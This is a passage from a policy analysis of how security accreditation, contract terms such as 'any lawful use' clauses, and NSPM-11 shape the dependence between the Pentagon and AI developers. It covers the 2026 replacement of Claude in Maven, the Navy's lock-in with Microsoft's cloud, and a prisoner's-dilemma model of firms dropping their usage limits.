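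The comparison with frontier AI is weakest when it comes to customers. Weapons makers sell their weapons almost entirely to the American military and the allies that Washington approves, while most of the leading AI developers sell mainly to civilians. The older record therefore gives little reason to expect military contracts alone to make these companies dependent. It gives more reason to worry about a company that loses its civilian customers to a better or cheaper rival while its Pentagon contracts continue, as the shipyards did in the 1980s.

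## What security accreditation requires, and whom it locks in

AI companies still have the civilian customers that the shipyards lost, so military sales alone are unlikely to make them dependent on the Pentagon, but security accreditation could. Before a company can handle sensitive data for the military, officials have to approve its cloud service and each system that uses it. For classified work, they also have to approve its staff, senior managers and owners. The company spends time and money on these approvals, and the government can withdraw them.

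In the two best-documented cases of lock-in, however, the military has had difficulty leaving its suppliers. These cases are the removal of Claude from classified systems in 2026 and the Navy's dependence on Microsoft's cloud.

### Approving a cloud service

Civilian agencies rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration runs. FedRAMP covers a whole cloud service, including its data centers, software and the provider's procedures for running them. The provider documents how it meets a standard list of security controls, about 320 for a service rated moderate and 410 for one rated high. An outside assessor paid by the provider tests the controls. An agency then reviews the results and authorizes the service, and other agencies can reuse its work.

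The traditional FedRAMP process often took a year or more and cost a company from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. In 2025 the GSA introduced a faster version, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated checks, and gave AI services priority. An approved company has to keep reporting on its security. If it falls short, an agency can withdraw its authorization, and the FedRAMP office can remove the service from its public list.

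The Pentagon adds its own grades, called impact levels, which set how sensitive the data on a cloud service may be. It has merged levels 1 and 3 into levels 2 and 4, respectively.

| Impact level | Data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-sensitivity unclassified data | A moderate FedRAMP approval is largely enough |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records | Extra Pentagon controls and a protected link to military networks |
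| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems | Separation from non-government customers |
| 6 | Data classified up to Secret | Separate infrastructure on the Secret network, with cleared staff |

DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, checks the conditions that FedRAMP does not cover. It then grants the service a provisional authorization at a given impact level and can later revoke that authorization. The Pentagon's shared cloud contract, JWCC, covers every impact level and classification and extends to places with poor or no connectivity, according to DISA's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Quality Assurance Surveillance Plan* (2021).

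The scale stops at Secret, and the intelligence agencies apply their own standards to Top Secret data. For this data, cloud companies build separate regions, which are groups of data centers with no connection to the public internet. Amazon opened the first for the CIA in 2014, and Microsoft later built its own. These regions have no civilian customers. Microsoft took about 18 months to get a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 onto its Top Secret cloud, where it arrived in May 2024.

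### Authorization to operate

A provisional authorization covers only the cloud host. A military office that builds a system on that cloud needs a separate authorization to operate (ATO). The office works out how sensitive its data are, chooses security controls, puts them in place and has assessors test them. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The official can attach conditions to the ATO, limit how long it lasts or withdraw it if the system becomes unsafe.

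The office can "inherit" controls that the host has already passed, such as guards at the data center, and test only what it has added. This saves a lot of work, but it also gives the office a reason to stay with the same host.

Even so, the process is slow. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said an ATO could take up to two years, by which time a model would be out of date (GovCIO, *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*). His office was testing AI agents to write some of the compliance documents. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown's CSET, calls federal cybersecurity compliance a major barrier between commercial technology and the military.

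According to CSET, companies new to military work lose the most time in the first half of the process, which reforms have barely changed. Letting one office reuse another's ATO has also not worked as well as intended. Both problems favor companies that already hold approvals. A start-up has to pay its engineers while it waits, and may have to repeat much of the process for its next military customer.

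Hegseth tried to remove these delays in January 2026. His AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026) listed ATOs, testing and contracting among the "blockers" to faster use of AI. He told officials to reuse approvals quickly and to have new models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

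The department did not meet the 30-day goal, at least at first. Vincent reported that it added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil more than six months after announcing its partnership with OpenAI. Contract talks or technical work may explain part of that delay.

The board can probably relax much of the authorization process and the impact levels, which are department policy. But FedRAMP has had a statutory basis since 2022, and the clearance rules rest on executive orders that a Pentagon board cannot repeal.

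Within those limits, the board could spare a newcomer months of review, but it also gives officials more discretion over individual companies. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth placed the team that removes these barriers in the research and engineering office. Emil Michael runs that office and also led the negotiations with Anthropic. An official gains leverage over companies if he can waive a review for one and let another wait. There is no public evidence that Michael has used the board this way, but the memorandum does little to prevent it.

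### Clearing the people and the company

Staff who handle classified information need personal security clearances, usually at the Secret or Top Secret level. An employer that needs cleared staff must sponsor them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates contractors' employees and decides most of their cases, considering factors such as foreign ties, debts and criminal records. Only US citizens can normally qualify.

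The government pays for the clearance investigation, but the company pays employees who may be unable to do the job until it ends. Top Secret cases commonly took about eight months in 2024 and 2025. DCSA can suspend or revoke a clearance, and the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to one. The employee can contest the decision before an administrative judge, but courts seldom review the security judgment itself.

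The citizenship rule matters to AI developers because many leading researchers come from other countries. A small cleared team may support a model whose main designers are not allowed to see how the military uses it.

The company needs a facility clearance too, which approves it as a legal entity and not just its building. The rules are in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company for work that requires classified access, so a company cannot request a clearance simply to attract military customers. Once sponsored, the company gives DCSA details of its owners, managers and business structure.

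The senior management official (often the chief executive), the security officer and the official in charge of detecting insider threats must be cleared to the same level as the company. Other directors and executives do not need clearances if the company formally excludes them from classified information. The government can refuse to work with a particular person at the top of the company, although it does not run the company.

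DCSA also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. The concern is whether a foreign investor could get at classified information or disrupt classified work. Companies must disclose foreign shareholders with 5 percent or more, as well as significant foreign debts and income. The remedy depends on how much power the investor has:

- If a foreign shareholder cannot appoint a director, a board resolution that shuts it out of classified matters may be enough.
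- If it has a seat on the board but no effective control, the company may need a security control agreement, with cleared American directors who oversee the arrangement.
- If it controls the company, it can accept a special security agreement, which may limit access to the most sensitive information, or hand most of its voting power to cleared US citizens.

Gulf state funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A small stake without a board seat would probably need only the mildest remedy. But a developer that wants to keep its clearance has a reason to refuse a foreign investor who demands more control, even if the money would pay for civilian products.

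DCSA charges no fee for a facility clearance, but the company has to pay for security staff, training and secure workspaces, and the process can take many months. The company must report changes in its owners or senior managers. DCSA can revoke the clearance, or invalidate it until the company fixes a problem. While the clearance is invalidated, the company cannot take on new classified work.

A large company can limit how far these rules apply to it by doing classified work through a subsidiary. Google, for example, sells to agencies through Google Public Sector. The parent must either hold a clearance at the same level as the subsidiary's or formally exclude itself from the subsidiary's classified information.

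### One model's path to a Secret network

Suppose a developer offers a chatbot to the public and has no classified data center. An Army office wants to use the same model to summarize Secret reports. The route would look roughly like this:

1. The developer finds a host with a level 6 authorization, either a cloud provider or an integrator that already works on one. If the host runs everything, the developer may not need access to classified information at all.

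2. The host installs an isolated copy. Its staff scan the model's files and move them onto the Secret network through a controlled transfer. The copy cannot search the web or contact the developer's servers, so any safety filter or monitoring tool that the public service runs separately has to move with it. The developer normally loses sight of what users ask.

3. Cleared staff operate the copy. If it fails, the developer's engineers can work on it directly only if they have clearances and a secure place to do so. Otherwise, they have to advise the host's staff without seeing the classified data.

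4. Assessors test the security controls, and the Army office checks whether the model summarizes reports well enough to use.

5. An authorizing official grants the ATO. The officials responsible for the network then grant an authority to connect, after considering the danger to other systems on it.

6. Each new version of the model has to go through some of this again. How much depends on what has changed and how cautious the authorizing official is.

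Wei and Shu recount that Anthropic took this kind of route with Claude in late 2024, through a partnership with Palantir and on Amazon's cloud. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that made Anthropic the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use.

A developer without approved infrastructure depends on Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle or an integrator such as Palantir. Some of these hosts are also competitors, since Google sells Gemini and Microsoft and Amazon have their own models. A developer can limit this dependence by working with several hosts, but each one has to prepare, secure and test its own copy of the model. Building a classified data center would give the developer more control, but the cost is hard to justify when classified work is a small part of its sales.

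### What the approvals let the government control

Together, these rules give the government real power over a company's classified business. It can veto the people who do classified work, object to the company's owners, and delay or reject a new version of a model. It can also shut the company out of classified networks without passing a law or buying shares in it.

A facility clearance gives DCSA little control over a developer's civilian business. DCSA cannot use it to set the price of a public chatbot or choose its training data. A developer can also give up its clearance, return the classified material and go on selling to everyone else. The main exception is foreign investment, because the same shareholders own the civilian and classified sides of the company.

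Accreditation also differs from the supply-chain-risk designation. A company that loses an approval loses the work that required it, whereas Anthropic feared that its designation would frighten civilian customers and companies with Pentagon contracts. Anthropic's losses are therefore poor evidence that accreditation itself prevents a developer from leaving.

The cloud providers have more to lose, since a Secret or Top Secret region has little use without the government. But they earn most of their revenue elsewhere, so they could survive writing one off. If accreditation makes companies obedient, it is probably because they hope for future classified sales, not because of the money they have already spent.

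### How hard it was to replace Claude

Palantir's Maven Smart System, which military staff use to plan strikes, was the hardest test of whether the Pentagon could leave an AI developer. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells Maven, but the comparison helps explain why the military would not want Maven interrupted.

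In February 2026, before the designation, one official said Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). In early March, the Pentagon allowed six months to phase out Claude.

Two weeks later, replacing Claude looked difficult. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), which carried Reuters reporting, said that Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, and would have to rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, the head of a defense software company, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the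 Pentagon needed more than a month to start moving operations in Iran to another model.

Some staff complied by going back to manual work. An official told Air Force Times that people were using Excel for data searches that Claude had handled. Others moved slowly because they were still building workflows with Claude or expected the two sides to settle. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay the phase-out in the hope of a deal. The sources are mostly anonymous people who opposed the change, but they include officials as well as contractors and describe specific problems.

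A source close to Palantir, by contrast, told Scientific American that swapping the model itself was simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said the rest of the switch would take longer because staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately and the replacement needed its own security reviews. Users had also learned which of Claude's answers to distrust. She worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

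The transition went faster than Saunders had predicted. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps had decided by March 20 not to use Claude in Maven. In September, according to Vincent, Michael told reporters that Palantir's work had moved to other models "months ago" and that the remaining classified systems would follow by the end of the month. On October 11, about seven months after the designation, Sankar said that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no effect on operations.

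Both men had reasons to play down the difficulty. Michael had led the dispute, and Sankar's company needed to reassure its largest customer. Nobody has published a test of the old and new systems on the same military tasks. Michael said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, but a contractor had complained in March that Grok gave inconsistent answers. The models may have improved between the two accounts.

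Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish what took four hours on government systems. The official also complained that GenAI.mil did not support AI agents or connect to email. Those gaps would slow users of any model, so the time difference does not show that the replacement models were worse.

The change was probably quick because the Pentagon kept Maven and replaced only one part of it, whereas Saunders was describing the replacement of an entire system. Palantir already had an approved platform, cleared staff and connections to military data, so it could replace Claude with another model. The Pentagon lost work and money, but it was not locked into Anthropic in any lasting way.

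It may be more dependent on Palantir as a result. Sankar said people who build applications on the platform can choose among models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. According to Stan, Sankar also said this ability to switch had driven Palantir's commercial growth. Customers may value a platform more when it makes models easier to replace.

As a possible remedy, the Pentagon's strategy memorandum directs program managers to require modular systems, with interfaces and documentation good enough for an outside company to connect its product without the main contractor's help. If officials enforce this for Maven, they could replace other parts of the system as well as the language model. They would still have to move the data and retrain users.

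Wei and Shu propose a system with replaceable models. Every model would deliver its results in a common format, so the rest of the system would not depend on one developer's conventions. If a model became unavailable, staff could switch to another or continue with fewer functions.

This design would have made Claude easier to replace, because workflows built around one model caused much of the trouble. But two models can give different answers in the same format, so somebody still has to test whether the replacement makes dangerous mistakes.

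Wei and Shu also want a right to freeze a version or return to an earlier one, which would protect the military from a bad update. This right is easier to enforce on an isolated network, because a developer cannot push an update over the internet. It is in tension with Hegseth's order to install new models within 30 days. Keeping the previous version approved and ready would allow both, but would mean maintaining two versions. The right did not help in the Anthropic dispute, because the Pentagon itself ruled out every version of Claude.

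### The Navy's difficulty in leaving Microsoft

Changing a cloud host can be much harder than changing a model. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, decided in 2025 to give Microsoft a JWCC order without competition. Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025) reported on the official document explaining the decision.

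In that document, *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions*, NAVSEA wrote that it had built the platform entirely with Microsoft's own tools, which stored its databases, encryption keys and security logs and ran its applications. Another Microsoft service moved data between level 5 and level 6. Other cloud companies offered similar services, but only Microsoft's had passed checks for the types and volume of data involved.

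The platform had an authority to operate and an authority to connect, and 15 Navy programs relied on it. Many of their security controls came from Microsoft's environment. Moving the platform would have meant rebuilding it and getting new approvals, which NAVSEA estimated would cause a delay of at least 36 months.

NAVSEA blacked out the estimated cost of leaving Microsoft, but it became public when a small contractor, G2 Ops, challenged the order before the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts. GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026) put that cost at $80 million and the expected value of the three-year order at $64.6 million. Even if a rival had offered three years of service for free, moving would have cost about $15 million more than staying. The Navy would also have had to pay for both clouds during the move.

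The $80 million estimate deserves some caution because NAVSEA was trying to justify buying without competition, which gave it a reason to make leaving look difficult. The GAO did not audit the figure when it denied the protest, which mainly concerned G2 Ops' rights in technology developed under an earlier contract. Amazon, Google and Oracle provide better evidence, because all three could have gained from the work but told NAVSEA they could not support the full system as it stood or in the time available.

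Accreditation is only one cause of this lock-in. NAVSEA's estimate combined new approvals with reengineering, so nobody can tell how much each would have added. Approvals and reengineering also reinforce each other, because changing the tools changes what officials have to approve.

According to GAO, the order was to move the programs into Bluewater, a cloud architecture that the government developed and owns. But the Navy still needed Microsoft's services to run it. NAVSEA also gave Amazon a cloud migration order without competition, which G2 Ops challenged in a separate GAO case. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2's Protests* (2026) reported that Amazon's order was worth $76 million. A military command can therefore use two suppliers without being able to choose between them for a particular job.

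The same thing may be happening elsewhere. PEO Digital, a Navy technology office, promotes a Microsoft service that gives Navy programs a ready-made ATO and security features they can inherit. This saves each program time but could make the service harder to leave later. GovConWire's *Microsoft Awarded $170M Air Force Task Order to Support Cloud One* reports that the Air Force gave Microsoft a $170.4 million order without competition to continue supporting its Cloud One program. A sole-source order alone does not prove lock-in, since an agency may have other reasons to keep its supplier.

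NAVSEA proposes to address its lock-in with open containers. A container packages an application with the supporting software it needs, so that the application can run on different clouds. NAVSEA already used containers but managed them with Microsoft's tools. Open tools should make future applications easier to move, but would not by themselves replace Microsoft's databases or its approved service for transferring data between security levels. A new host would also still need authorization.

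The Navy has also widened its choice of clouds. In June its Neptune Cloud Management Office, which manages cloud purchases, placed orders with all four JWCC vendors. One reason it gave was to reduce dependence on any single point of failure. This should help programs that have not yet chosen a host, but a program already built around one company's tools gains little from a contract with another company until someone pays to rebuild the program.

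The planned successor to JWCC, the Unified Cloud Marketplace, has a similar limitation. It will offer only services with a provisional authorization, according to the official notice on FedOps. A small company can join only after passing the security review, so the government still controls who may sell there.

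## Whether common contract terms make many suppliers act as one

A company needs security approval to sell AI to the military, and its contract determines how the military may use its models. If every supplier accepts the same terms, the Pentagon can switch suppliers without losing any use it cares about. By May 2026, eight companies had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. But the known agreements differ on who controls a model's safeguards, and the government's main civilian purchasing agency has withdrawn a similar demand.

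### How the clause spread

Hegseth made the demand a general rule on January 9, 2026. In his AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War, he gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

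Even when a contract permits a use, a model can refuse the request because its developer trained it to, or a separate filter can block it. Tillipman thinks the wording of Hegseth's second instruction reasonably covers these technical limits as well as contract language.

In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors that their willingness to support every lawful military use might now affect whether they win awards. It also raised the possibility of a "bifurcated product strategy", with a separate version for the military. A company that did this could meet the Pentagon's terms without changing what it sells to everyone else.

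OpenAI accepted a version of the clause in February and Google did in April, followed by the eight agreements of May 1. In *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, the department wrote that American leadership depends on developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for its missions. The only contract language in the announcement is "lawful operational use", which alone is weak evidence that the eight companies signed the same terms. OpenAI's agreement also permits all lawful purposes but adds limits.

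The eight companies also gave up less than their number suggests. Oracle mainly hosts other companies' models. Nvidia releases open-weight models, whose use it cannot supervise. The clause matters most to developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which control access to their best models and have published limits on how those models may be used.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's

OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Intelligence staff who handle private information must follow existing legal authorities, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

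On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a limit on autonomous weapons, but OpenAI's published limit depends on rules that the government writes and interprets. Anthropic reportedly wanted its two exceptions, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, written as explicit prohibitions that it could enforce. If the Pentagon changed its policy so that a new type of drone could attack without human approval, OpenAI's limit might no longer apply, because no policy would require human control. Under the terms Anthropic wanted, it could still have objected that the drone was fully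 autonomous.

OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. A sentence about testing cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but the sentence about human control mentions department policy without a date. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle whether later changes could loosen the limits.

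Even if its policy never changed, the Pentagon would have a good deal of discretion, because the 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

Tillipman sees a similar weakness in the ban on "intentional" surveillance. If an analyst asks a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the answer includes a detailed account of several Americans, the department could argue that it never intended to monitor them. To prevent this, the contract would have to define domestic surveillance to include results the analyst could have foreseen.

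OpenAI relies heavily on its technical safeguards. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other protections it runs around the model. It provides the model only through the cloud and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. These safeguards could stop a forbidden use as it happens, while a legal dispute would begin only afterward.

OpenAI's published wording does not settle what happens if a filter blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI could cite its discretion over the safety stack, and the Pentagon could cite its right to all lawful uses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped the company's models would be good enough for the government to accept them "even if our safety stack annoys them". That is a bargaining position, and it could weaken if a competitor's model caught up.

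OpenAI's legal remedies are weaker than its technical ones. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later under the Contract Disputes Act. Agreements known as "other transactions" fall outside that act, so a supplier has only the dispute procedures it negotiated. OpenAI has not said which type of agreement it signed. It says it could end the agreement if the government broke the terms, but by then the contested use would already have happened.

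Even a right to terminate might not be enough. Tillipman recounts a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

### Google's terms

Google apparently accepted less control than OpenAI. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*, Google must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The agreement says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

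Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google said it remained committed to the principle that nobody should use AI for these purposes without appropriate human oversight.

A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). The other details come from a report in The Information. That report relied on one anonymous source, and Google never confirmed the specific terms, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

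| Issue | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms | Anthropic's reported request |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful uses, with two exceptions |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, though perhaps not binding | No mass surveillance |
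| Autonomous weapons | Not where law or policy requires human control | Not without appropriate human oversight, though perhaps not binding | No fully autonomous weapons |
| Technical safeguards | OpenAI has full discretion | Google adjusts them on request | Anthropic can enforce its limits |

If the reports about Google are accurate, suppliers still differ in some ways despite the common clause, but those differences may not restrict the Pentagon much. If OpenAI's filter blocks a request, an office with access to both companies' models could try Google's. The filter would keep OpenAI's model out of the task but wouldn't prevent the task. For the Pentagon, several suppliers with different limits can therefore work like one supplier with the loosest of those limits.

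Giving staff a choice of models also has ordinary benefits. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop that it lets them compare the models' speed and accuracy and learn that the systems behave differently. The Pentagon's preference for several models is therefore poor evidence that it wants to get around any one company's safeguards.

### The civilian agency's retreat

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed its own AI clause in March 2026. The draft gave agencies a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, a system also "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", according to Baker Botts, a law firm. The clause would override a company's terms of service wherever the two conflicted.

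The draft would also let the government test a system for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time without disclosing its methods, as the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2026) explained. Contractors would have to report security incidents within 72 hours and then provide daily updates.

The GSA's draft for civilian agencies limited refusals more than the terms OpenAI published for classified military work. OpenAI kept control of its safety stack at the Pentagon, but an agency processing benefit claims under the GSA's draft could have insisted that the model answer.

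After companies objected, the GSA published a much narrower version, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), in the Federal Register on June 17. Under this version, agencies could use a model only for the purposes and work described in the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The GSA also exempted language models embedded in common products such as word processors.

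The law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the GSA had also removed the ban on refusals. The new clause would still override conflicting vendor terms, but most of its requirements concern government data, so a usage policy that ruled out surveillance, for example, would not necessarily conflict with it.

The revision would bring suppliers under common terms differently, by requiring the main contractor to obtain written assurances from the model's developer, its host, the integrator and the company that delivers the finished service. A developer that sells only through an integrator would therefore have to accept government rules on handling data, even without its own government contract.

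Several large companies still objected. Nvidia argued that the clause would exclude publishers of open models, because they could not guarantee what happened to government data on other people's computers. Palantir asked the GSA to withdraw the proposal and disputed its authority to make such a government-wide rule. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns* (Will, 2026) counted more than 75 comments and reported in August that the GSA was still considering the rule.

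This episode suggests that the Pentagon's terms need not spread to the rest of the government. The GSA dropped the two provisions closest to Hegseth's demands. It had published a draft, so companies could object to the same text at the same time. At the Pentagon, each company negotiated separately and largely in private, without knowing exactly what its rivals would accept.

### What NSPM-11 requires

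On June 5, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military, intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It orders agencies to use more suppliers and reduce what any supplier can do to a system after selling it.

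Section 2(c) goes further than an "any lawful use" clause. Agencies must ensure that no company has the "capability" to disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or to prevent its use. Companies must also be unable to make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor's promise never to switch off a model would not be enough if the vendor could still do so.

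This requirement is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's arrangement, which relies on the company running and updating its own filters. An update that blocked a new category of military requests might count as a material change, or as preventing the system's use. The Pentagon could solve this by approving updates in advance, but then it would share control of the safety stack. A copy of the system that the developer cannot access would meet the requirement more easily but leave the developer with less control.

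Under section 3(b), agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. They must also end contracts in which such a company is a subcontractor, so a developer could not avoid the penalty by selling through Palantir. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to one year and must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

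Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) probably goes too far in describing this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A single refusal is not a repeated pattern, and a written limit does not by itself enable a company to disable anything. But the policies are vague enough that officials could treat a series of refused requests as preventing the system's use. They also cover matters such as ideological bias, so an agency could end a contract for reasons unrelated to military limits.

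Other provisions affect how closely the companies work with the government and with each other:

| Section | What agencies must do | Likely effect on the companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2(c) | Prevent vendors from disabling or secretly changing systems | Puts them under a common term |
| 3(b) | End contracts and subcontracts after repeated violations | Makes refusal more costly |
| 4(a) | Speed up the purchase of leading models from several vendors | Keeps them separate and competing |
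| 4(c) | Offer security help to willing companies | Ties them more closely to the government, if they choose |
| 4(f) | Start joint exchanges of data and models | Mainly joins the agencies' systems |
| 5(b) | Create a reserve of AI experts from outside the government | Could bring staff from rival companies into the same work |

Section 4(f) mainly concerns the government, though it sounds like the clearest step toward one joined system. The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence are to share data and models for tasks they have in common. An exchange might offer models from both OpenAI and Google, but neither company would have to show the other how its model works or help the other train a new one.

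Sections 4(c) and 5(b) could bring the companies closer together. Under 4(c), agencies can help willing companies vet their employees, test their models against attack and secure their data centers. Agencies can also support joint security research that companies could not do alone. The provision mentions protection against distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train an imitation. Crowell & Moring wonders whether joining the reserve of experts under 5(b) will become an informal condition of doing business with the Pentagon.

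Section 4(a) keeps the companies separate but also makes each one easier to drop. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations see using several vendors as a hedge, with termination as a fallback.

The memorandum's deadlines passed on September 3 and October 3. The Pentagon's clearest progress on using several vendors is adding ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, but it had planned that before the memorandum.

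There is less evidence of progress elsewhere. The update to Directive 3000.09 was still pending in July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed it. No new version appears to have come out since. It is unclear whether any agency has ended a contract under section 3(b) or opened an exchange under 4(f). Some of this work may be secret, since the memorandum called for a classified annex.

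### Why each company might give way

Companies that all want to keep their limits can still end up dropping them. Suppose the Pentagon plans to spend $100 million a year on AI, and Firm A and Firm B offer equally good models. Each firm values its limits at $30 million a year, because they help it keep employees and customers and because its leaders believe in them. If both firms keep their limits or both drop them, they split the work evenly. If only one drops them, it gets all the work.

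The table shows the total value to each firm in millions of dollars:

| | Firm B keeps its limits | Firm B drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its limits** | A gets 80, B gets 80 | A gets 30, B gets 100 |
| **Firm A drops its limits** | A gets 100, B gets 30 | A gets 50, B gets 50 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. If Firm B keeps its limits, Firm A gets 80 by keeping its own and 100 by dropping them. If Firm B drops its limits, Firm A gets 30 by keeping its own and 50 by dropping them. Firm A therefore does better by dropping its limits whatever Firm B does. Firm B faces the same choice, so both drop their limits and get 50 each, although each would have had 80 if both had kept them.

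Let R be the value of the contract and L the value a firm places on its limits. When its rival holds out, a firm compares R/2 + L with R. When its rival gives way, it compares L with R/2. In both cases it drops its limits if

L < R/2

In the example, any firm that values its limits at less than $50 million gives way.

By this formula, large AI companies should find it easy to keep their limits. If OpenAI dropped its limits and lost customers who provided just 1 percent of its 2025 revenue, it would lose about $130 million a year, more than the whole contract in the example. But the government can also punish a company that refuses to drop its limits, which changes the formula.

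Suppose each firm values its limits at $70 million, and a firm that keeps them while the other drops them loses $40 million in civilian sales because the government labels it a risk. The government does not punish both firms, because it needs at least one supplier. If both keep their limits, each gets $120 million. If only one drops them, it gets $100 million and the other gets $30 million. If both drop them, each gets $50 million.

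Firm A now prefers to keep its limits if it expects Firm B to keep its own, since 120 is more than 100. But if it expects Firm B to give way, it prefers to give way too, since 50 is more than 30. With a punishment of D, it is stable for both firms to keep their limits, and also for both to give way, whenever L is between R/2 and R/2 + D. A company can therefore value its limits highly and still drop them because it does not trust its rival to keep its own.

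Altman's remarks to employees fit this version. He expected at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." His guess is not evidence of xAI's actual terms, but in the example, expecting a rival to comply is enough to make a firm give way. Fortune (2026) noted that by April, Google could point out that several rivals had already agreed and that refusing carried legal and business risks.

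The result doesn't hold if one model is clearly better. Suppose Firm A's model is so good that the Pentagon would give it $80 million of the work even if the firm kept its limits. Keeping the limits would then be worth $110 million to Firm A, while dropping them could bring in at most $100 million, so it would keep them whatever Firm B did.

Such a lead has to last, though, and Anthropic's head start on classified networks had mostly gone by September.

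The Pentagon could also remove the pressure by offering every company the same limits, because no company could then win work by giving them up. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies. If the reports about Google's weaker terms are right, those terms did not become the standard. The companies could instead agree to insist on the same limits, but competitors that coordinate their terms risk breaking antitrust law.

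### Israel's Project Nimbus

Two vendors accepted similar terms in Israel. In 2021, the Israeli government chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that covers ministries and the military. A Finance Ministry lawyer said at the time that the contract barred the companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies.

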